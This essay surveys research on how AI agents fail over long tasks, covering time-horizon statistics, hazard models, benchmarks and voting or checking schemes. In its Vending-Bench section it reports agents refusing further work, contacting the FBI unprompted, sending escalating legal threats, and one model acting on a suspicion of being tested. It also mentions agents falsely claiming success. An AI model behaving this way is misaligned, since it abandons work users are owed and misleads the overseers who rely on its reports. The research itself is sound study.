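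Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If runs were independent and METR's curves gave the right chance of success for each task, an AI's repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends heavily on which task it gets, even among tasks that take people equally long. This rules out the simplest version of compounding, in which each minute of human work carries the same independent risk on every task. Errors could still compound over an agent's own steps, since the tasks an agent always fails may contain more of them.

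Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their statistical model estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the AIs that tried it. It then fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, allowing for related tasks that tend to be hard or easy together. The curve is close to straight over most of its length, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

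In METR's data, two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AIs. One possible reason is that the longer tasks take people more time to read and type, which adds little difficulty for an AI. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones, since they are 15 times as long and 0.9^15 is 0.21.

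So equal jumps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for GPT-4-era models, and some of those estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals when Nguyen and Fithian use their own curve. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

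In October, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the straight line might not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the existing collection. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply. METR's November tasks extend into that range. The time a task takes humans also predicts agents' success less well in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships in METR's tests of video understanding and in a broad study of labour-market tasks.

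They found support for METR's trend, though not for its units. Their model gives each AI a general ability score that does not use human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. The growth in horizons is therefore strong evidence that models are getting better at software tasks in general, but weaker evidence about how well they handle task length in particular.

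The human times are uncertain too. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 could be anything from 2.3 to about 12 hours.

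The doubling time is steadier because an error that changes all human times by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by a single factor, which doesn't affect the growth rate. But if METR gave the harder tasks to better professionals, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

### Adding steps on purpose

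Researchers can separate length from difficulty more cleanly by making longer versions of the same task. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running totals, but adding numbers is much simpler than most of what agents do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a benchmark called HORIZON, which defines a task's length as the fewest actions needed to finish it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, even if a real agent takes more actions.

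HORIZON covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. It lengthens operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip, typically one or two permission checks per level for an operating-system task and two or three filtering operations for a database task. It lengthens website and robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one, which also makes the agent keep track of several goals. Each level includes all the tasks from the level below, so that the kind of task stays the same as the length grows. The study used more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

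Agents' success stayed fairly steady or declined slowly over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply to near-total failure. Success on website tasks collapsed after very few extensions, and robot tasks also got much harder after minimal extensions. Agents maintained moderate success for longer on operating system and database tasks. After the drop, the differences between models mostly disappeared because all of them did badly.

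Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to small error rates that compound from step to step. But with a constant error rate, each added subtask would lower success by fewer percentage points than the one before. If an agent completed each subtask 80% of the time, for example, its success on jobs with one to five subtasks would be 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%. The actual decline was slow at first and then sharp, which means that later subtasks lowered success more than earlier ones.

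On the Towers of Hanoi, a collapse in success could look more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. HORIZON's levels add only a few actions each, so that explanation is weaker there. Wang and colleagues also describe a robot that reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three steps in a row. With a 5% error rate per step, it would still complete three steps 86% of the time, so something other than the number of steps must have made the task harder.

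Wang and colleagues had a language model sort failed runs into seven types of failure, and a run could belong to more than one. Planning errors and lost information became more common as tasks grew longer. In one type, the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context. For example, an agent shopping for new goods sets the right filter, goes through many pages and then puts a refurbished item in the cart. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to make such a mistake, and also makes the mistake more likely each time because there is more text between the instruction and the action.

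The labels are reasonably consistent, though the researchers checked them on only 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human experts scored 0.61 with each other, and the language model scored 0.84 with a human. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so newer agents can probably handle longer tasks before failing. Because HORIZON compares tasks of the same kind, it is better evidence than METR's curve for the claim that lengthening a task makes agents fail. But the longer versions are also harder to plan and remember, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps.

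### Error rates and the growth in horizons

If the multiplication rule held, each of METR's horizons would correspond to an error rate, and doubling the horizon would halve that rate. The half-life model of agents' success assumes the same risk of failure in every minute of human work. On that assumption, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to an error rate of 18% per minute, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 0.2%, and a horizon of 40 hours to 0.03%. The error rate would fall by about 70% a year if the horizon doubled every seven months, and by 90% if it doubled every 3.6 months.

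These rates count only the errors an agent fails to repair. Under the rule, an agent could therefore double its horizon by repairing 90% of its errors instead of 80%, and double it again by repairing 95%.

A horizon can also double because a model learns to do tasks it used to fail every time. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose a new model solves half of those every time and does no better on the rest. It would then succeed on 67% of tasks of that length, compared with GPT-5's 50%. If the odds of success double at every length, the horizon on a curve with β = 0.6 grows from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about five hours. The new model could still make as many mistakes as GPT-5 on every task that GPT-5 could sometimes complete.

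## Do agents fail at a steady rate or in sudden breakdowns?

METR's curves show how often agents fail on tasks of a given length, but not when in a run they fail. An agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks may have the same small chance of failing in every minute. It may also fail mostly at the start, or work well for a long time and then suddenly break down. Anyone who supervises the agent, or wants to predict how it will do on a ten-hour task, needs to know which pattern it follows.

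Statisticians describe such patterns with two linked quantities. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The survival curve, S(t), is the chance of reaching time t without a failure. If H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, then

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

With a hazard of 1% per minute, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1 after 100 minutes, and the chance of survival is 37%. The multiplication rule gives the same figure for 100 steps with a 1% chance of failure at each.

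An agent can fail suddenly even if its risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. A radioactive atom, for example, has the same chance of decaying in every second, but it decays all at once. How the risk changes during a task and how abruptly a run goes wrong are therefore separate questions that need different evidence.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% time horizon, T50, is a half-life:

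S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64% of two-hour ones. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, the horizon for any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The last column of the table applies this formula to METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

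| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 48 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 4.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/690 | 28 seconds |

The PDF of Ord's essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) mistakenly gives 1/70 for both 99% and 99.9%. The web version gives the correct figure for 99.9%, 1/700.

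Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and found, without a formal test, that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The exponential curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR had estimated these at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord argued that if the exponential model is right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

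METR's results for people didn't fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicted that they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. He also suggested that the curve might decline slowly because it combined people of different abilities.

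### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with time:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T50)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that survives the early stages becomes less likely to fail. If κ is 0.6, each doubling of the time cuts the hazard by 24%.

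Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because κ was below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the same curve without it.

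The table compares three Weibull curves with METR's logistic curve, using a slope of β = 0.6 for the latter.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% | 58% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 12% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. This shortens the horizon most when users need high reliability. Going from κ = 1 to κ = 0.6 shrinks the 99% horizon from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160. An agent with a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 16 seconds, compared with 4.6 minutes under the half-life model (κ = 1).

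The Weibull curve and METR's curve are similar around the 50% horizon, where most of the useful data are, and Hamilton found that METR's curve fit slightly better overall. The curves differ more for very short tasks. With the slopes in the table, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a sixth as long as METR's, and in Hamilton's analysis, according to Ord, it is a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible beforehand, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

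The Weibull curve must be wrong for people on very short tasks, and it may be wrong there for agents too. With κ at 0.37, the 99% horizon is about 1/93,000 of the 50% horizon. For people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, that is 0.06 seconds, which is too short even to read a task.

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, a given growth in horizons implies a smaller drop in error rates than it would under a constant hazard. Cutting the hazard by some factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by the same factor only when the hazard is constant, although Ord states in the web version of his 2025 essay that this is true whatever the shape of the survival curve. With κ at 0.6, halving the hazard throughout multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the hazard at any given point in a task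 falls by 75%, compared with 90% under the half-life model.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

Hamilton's result can't show that an agent becomes more reliable once it has got through the early part of a task, because METR's data record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when a run went wrong. In an ordinary survival study, doctors follow the same patients and note when each one dies. In METR's data, the success rate at four hours comes from four-hour tasks, so it doesn't directly measure how reliable an agent is in the fourth hour of an eight-hour task.

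Suppose an agent fails only by misreading its instructions in the first minute, and longer tasks have longer instructions. Its success rate will fall as tasks get longer, and a Weibull curve may fit the results well, even though every failure happened at the start.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the hazard seem to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard on each. It would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has κ = 0.62, close to what Hamilton found for AI models, even though the hazard doesn't fall during any task.

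Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. METR's data make it likely, since Nguyen and Fithian's results imply that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so we should expect some apparent decline in the hazard. The lower κ for people may have a similar cause, since their curve combines different people as well as different tasks. The lower κ therefore isn't good evidence that people are better at recovering from mistakes, though they may well be.

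Estimates of κ for a single model are also noisy. Before seeing Hamilton's results for Claude Opus 4.5, Ord was fairly sure that its κ would be closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its κ turned out to be similar to other models'. Ord found this puzzling and thought the small amount of data might explain it.

### Repeating the same task

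Having an agent attempt each task many times can help separate bad luck from hard tasks. The measure pass^k is the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that answers customers' questions needs a high pass^k, but a high pass@k may be enough for an agent that looks for a proof, because a program can pick out the attempt that worked.

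If c out of n attempts at a task succeeded, researchers can estimate pass^k by counting groups of k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in six attempts, 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 40%.

How quickly pass^k falls as k increases shows how much failures depend on the task. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If each attempt at the rest has a 50% chance of success, then across all the tasks, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time and six attempts all succeed 34% of the time. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts would all succeed less than 2% of the time. A user can get reliable work in the first case by finding out which tasks the agent is good at, but no choice of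 tasks would help in the second.

Like METR's horizons, pass^k is based only on whether each run succeeds or fails. To find out how a run goes wrong, researchers have to read what the agent did.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a long job made up of easy parts. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a second AI when to restock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also did the job for five hours.

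| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

Most failures began when an agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, that the goods had arrived and ordered a restock. The goods often came later in the day, so the restocking failed. A person would have waited a few hours or checked again, but the agents looked for a more serious explanation.

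In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model decided the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, then refused to do any more work. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing its next action in words instead of calling the tool, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced a supplier had cheated it, sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

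The first mistake in these runs was small and could have happened with any delivery. It did so much damage because the agents rarely recovered from it. In the earlier example of a system that leaves the track and returns to it, this would correspond to an ordinary error rate and a recovery rate close to zero. The agents' own messages may have made things worse, since a model that has repeatedly written that its business is dead has that claim in its context, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this.

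Recovery was possible. Near the start of one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, and it produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It later inferred from the date of an email that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock, and it then made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that the breakdowns came simply from the growing length of the text. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that limit was reached. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. With only nine models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, so the amount of text probably had some effect.

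Every run of Vending-Bench had the same task, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain the differences between runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, while the fifth did well. Three of GPT-4o mini's runs also failed early. The risk of failure does seem to be highest at the start, when the agent handles its first deliveries. But most models' sales eventually stopped, so agents that got through the start could still fail later.

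The average score also doesn't show how unreliable the best model was. Sonnet ended with more than twice as much money as o3-mini on average, but it made a profit in three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. By the formula for pass^2, the chance that two runs both made a profit was 30% for Sonnet and 60% for o3-mini.

### Newer models on a longer test

The models in that study are now old. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version from Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson work. It runs for a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. An agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

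In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515, give or take $1,074. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. An earlier model, Grok 4.3, had averaged $35.

Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a consistent rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse. Running a language model for thousands of messages therefore does not inevitably cause the breakdowns seen in 2025. Better models avoid them for at least a year, on a test whose rules would give them many more chances to go wrong. Andon Labs changed the tools along with the task, so better notes and reminders may also have helped.

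A low score on the new test doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke down. The leading models were also good at finding cheap suppliers and bargaining with them. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected all year that it was being tested, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its caution cost it money throughout the year, without a sudden collapse.

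### Losing a solution that was already right

Programming agents can also ruin work that was going well. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 runs in which seven models, using three kinds of agent software, tried to fix real faults in programs. They knew which files and functions the programmers' original fix for each fault had changed, so they could check whether an agent had opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them.

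The more capable models usually found the right code to change. Between 65% and 69% of their failures with SWE-Agent, one of the agent programs, came after the agent had edited the right functions, on a standard set of 500 bugs in Python projects. The researchers then sorted 914 such failures, from all seven models, by what had gone wrong.

In 266 of them (29%), the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in its final answer. In another 97 (11%), it had written something close to the correct fix and later overwritten or damaged it. Kim and colleagues call both patterns coherence collapse. One of the patterns is unrelated to run length, which counts against the idea that all such failures happen because the context fills up.

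The evidence is clearest for five runs in which the agent at some point had exactly the same fix as the original programmers but abandoned it. All five fixes passed when the researchers ran the official tests on them. In 25 more runs, the agent came very close to the original fix. These 30 runs make up about 2% of the 1,607 failures the researchers could classify for SWE-Agent on these faults.

For the other runs, "coherence collapse" may be an overstatement. Kim and colleagues count a fix as nearly correct if it shares more than half of its tokens with the original, but such a fix can still fail to work. An agent that repeatedly changes the same file may never have understood the fault. The study does show that many runs fail after the agent has searched successfully, which we wouldn't expect if the risk of failure were the same at every step.

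Agents can also fail because they keep working after they have the right answer, so the risk of failure lasts until they stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of an agent trained for runs of different lengths. On a task with the text editor Vim, the 8K-horizon version succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while the 16K version succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23. On another task, the 16K version often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and introduced a new error while correcting it. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from setbacks.

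### What happens before a run fails

Failures often seem to begin at a definite point. In the HORIZON study, Wang and colleagues illustrate failures on websites with extracts of only two to four steps. They say that within a brief window, the agent typically either takes a path it can't recover from, for instance by breaking one of the user's conditions, or starts repeating actions that change nothing. But they chose these extracts as examples, and someone who looks for a turning point in a failed run will usually find one.

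A slower change may come before the turning point. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a study of agents on long exploration tasks, describes "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to its early assumptions and habits and stops trying alternatives. In runs by GLM-4.5, the median entropy of the model's output fell steadily in three settings. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, so its output was becoming more predictable. Entropy would also fall if the model had learned how to do the task. But if locking does occur, an agent may lose its ability to adapt long before it meets a problem that requires adapting.

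Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, looked for a warning sign in the agent's reasoning, where it mentions a conflict and then carries on without resolving it. In one run, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influenced which others, and knew that nothing influenced the variable U. Its analysis showed two variables influencing U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the condition, then reversed the direction of both influences without asking whether the analysis had gone wrong, and the run failed.

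The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 model on command-line programming tasks. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). With a second model, Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pandya and colleagues did nearly as well with a much simpler method, counting words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" in the agent's reasoning. Fourteen of the 16 runs with the most such words failed. The pattern they describe may therefore mostly be a sign that the agent is having difficulty, and the study doesn't show that resolving the conflict would have prevented the failure.

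Both studies of warning signs and turning points mostly use runs far shorter than a year of Vending-Bench. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 runs to find where agents go wrong. These runs averaged 33 steps on command-line tasks, 28 on software repairs and 10 on biology problems. Patterns found over 30 steps may not hold over thousands of messages.

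The warning in Pandya and colleagues' study also came late. In failed runs that triggered it, the warning typically first appeared 84% of the way through, with about nine reasoning steps left. The researchers conclude that a monitor could use the warning to stop a run near the end, but not to decide early which runs deserve more computing time.

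## Can checking and voting keep errors from adding up?

A warning near the end of a run saves little of the work, so a system does better if it catches each error before later steps depend on it. It can do a step several times and keep the majority answer, or test the result against something outside the model, such as a program that checks proofs. Both methods can keep errors from adding up over very long tasks, but only on certain kinds of work.

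### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can work reliably even if every part sometimes fails. He treated a computer as a network of simple parts that each give the wrong output with probability ε. If nothing corrects the errors, the output of a long chain of such parts is eventually no better than a coin toss.

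His first remedy was to build everything in triplicate and pass on the majority's answer. If each of three copies is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that takes the majority can fail too, so the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1%, one round of voting cuts an error rate of 10% to 3.7%, a second cuts it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it down to about 1.03%, where it stays. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts to 50% despite the voting. These figures are for the most favourable arrangement of parts, and the proof for networks in general required ε to be below 0.73%.

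Tripling the machine at every stage also takes too many parts, about 2 × 10^76 for a calculation 160 stages deep. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. After every operation, extra parts restore the signal by pushing the bundle back towards all on or all off. This works if ε is below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could average eight hours between errors if each bundle had 14,000 wires. That was impractical in the 1950s, but he calculated that, with parts this reliable, 25% more wires would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable.

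The machine needs redundancy throughout, because a vote at the end can't help if most copies are already wrong. Gács (1986) developed this theory further and applied the same principle to memory, since information stored during a computation decays and so "must be actively maintained".

All of this assumes that errors are random. Von Neumann warned that when a part's output feeds back into the same part, it may happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes" and keeps repeating them. Self-conditioning causes a similar problem in language models.

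### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a method for choosing the next move. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call.

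No call includes the earlier moves, so old mistakes can't influence new ones through the text. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. In the Apple study, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong earlier on a larger puzzle. The models and prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the trouble in the Apple study came from writing out a long solution in one go.

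For each move, the software collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Short responses were wrong about 0.1% of the time, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one long response, the model misjudged which moves were legal and then looped until it ran out of tokens.

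The researchers first tested several models on a sample of moves to see which would be cheapest. Small models that didn't reason at length made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Of the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, was much cheaper for the whole job. An open model, GPT-OSS-20B, would have been cheaper still, but its provider was less reliable. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini and required the winning answer to lead by three votes, which they calculated would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

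The run had no errors. Without voting, an error rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 1,000 wrong moves. The software settled nearly all the moves within the first few votes, so the moves that needed more votes added almost nothing to the cost.

### How voting changes the arithmetic

Suppose there are only two possible answers at each step, and each vote is right 99% of the time. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Changing every vote to its opposite gives an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is 99^k times as likely as the second. The same is true of every such pair, so the wrong answer wins with probability

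1 / (1 + 99^k).

For a task of s steps with accuracy p per vote, the chance that every step comes out right is

P(success) = [1 + ((1−p)/p)^k]^(−s).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with p at 99%.

| Lead required | Wrong answer wins a step | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
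| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

The multiplication rule still holds, but each extra vote in the required lead cuts the per-step error rate by a factor of 99. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate. A lead of three gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if no more than about 0.36% of votes are wrong.

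The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). At 99% accuracy, raising the lead from four votes to five lets the system attempt a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success, for about 124 times the cost.

Less accurate models can also do the job, but they need more votes:

| Accuracy per vote | Lead needed for a 95% chance | Average votes per step |
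|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

With two possible answers, voting works whenever the model is right more than half the time. Von Neumann's limits were stricter because the parts that computed the majority vote could fail too. In MAKER, ordinary software counts the votes and practically never miscounts.

Keeping the cost down requires small steps. If each call made 500 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of calls would get every move right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost more than 100 times as much as with one move per call.

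### What voting needs

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because people already know how to divide the task into steps, and the prompt contains the rule for each one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. In a smaller experiment, they had the model propose ways to split up a multiplication and vote on the proposals as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards tasks without a ready-made plan, though a research project is much harder to divide up than a multiplication.

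The next call must also receive everything it needs in an exact form. For the puzzle, that is the positions of 20 disks on three pegs and the last move. An agent repairing a program may need to know why it rejected an earlier fix or what it suspects about a file it hasn't opened, and a short summary can easily omit this. Votes on repairs are also harder to count, because two good repairs rarely match word for word. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the model could also judge wrongly.

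Finally, the votes must not tend towards the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Over the full million moves, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, especially when the software kept long responses and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses removed some of the shared errors.

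Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some responses treated the first disk in a list as the top one. The two wrong answers that the researchers reproduce contain the same illegal move but describe the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers. If the descriptions had matched, the software would have counted both as votes for the same wrong answer.

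Voting can fail when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model copies the dates from 1,000 invoices into a database, with an error rate of 0.1% on 999 of them. The last invoice, from a British supplier, is dated 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March 70% of the time. Its average error rate is 0.17%. If every invoice had that error rate, rereading each date until one answer led by three votes would almost guarantee a perfect database. But on the last invoice, the right date wins that vote 7% of the time, compared with 30% if the model reads it just once. If the required lead were ten votes, the right date would win about once in 5,000 times.

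Rewording the question or asking different models may reduce such errors, but this won't help if every model tends to misread dates in the same way. Calling the supplier would settle the question.

### Checking against the world

An outside check can find a mistake even when every attempt contains it. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test runs the code and compares the output with the expected result. In the puzzle, a few lines of code could have rejected both wrong answers for move 10,241, since each put a larger disk on a smaller one.

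Checking can also work when the right answer isn't the most common one. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a vote may well choose a wrong answer, but a perfect check will find a right one after ten attempts on average.

How often the system checks its work matters a great deal. The table shows this for a 1,000-step task with a 1% error rate per step, where the system repeats any work that fails a check.

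| Check | Average number of steps run | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| Perfect, at the end only | 23 million | 100% |
| Perfect, after every 10 steps | 1,100 | 100% |
| After every 10 steps, but misses a tenth of faulty blocks | 1,100 | 35% |

With frequent checks, an error wastes at most ten steps. But even a check that catches 90% of faulty blocks leaves the task more likely to fail than to succeed, because the errors it misses add up at a rate of about 1% per block.

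*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) adds frequent checks to agents that use computers. One copy of the model, the manager, sets a small subtask, and a second copy carries it out. A third, the auditor, then inspects the files, the screen or the running programs with read-only tools. The manager marks work as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, whatever the second copy reported. This should keep false claims of success from affecting later decisions.

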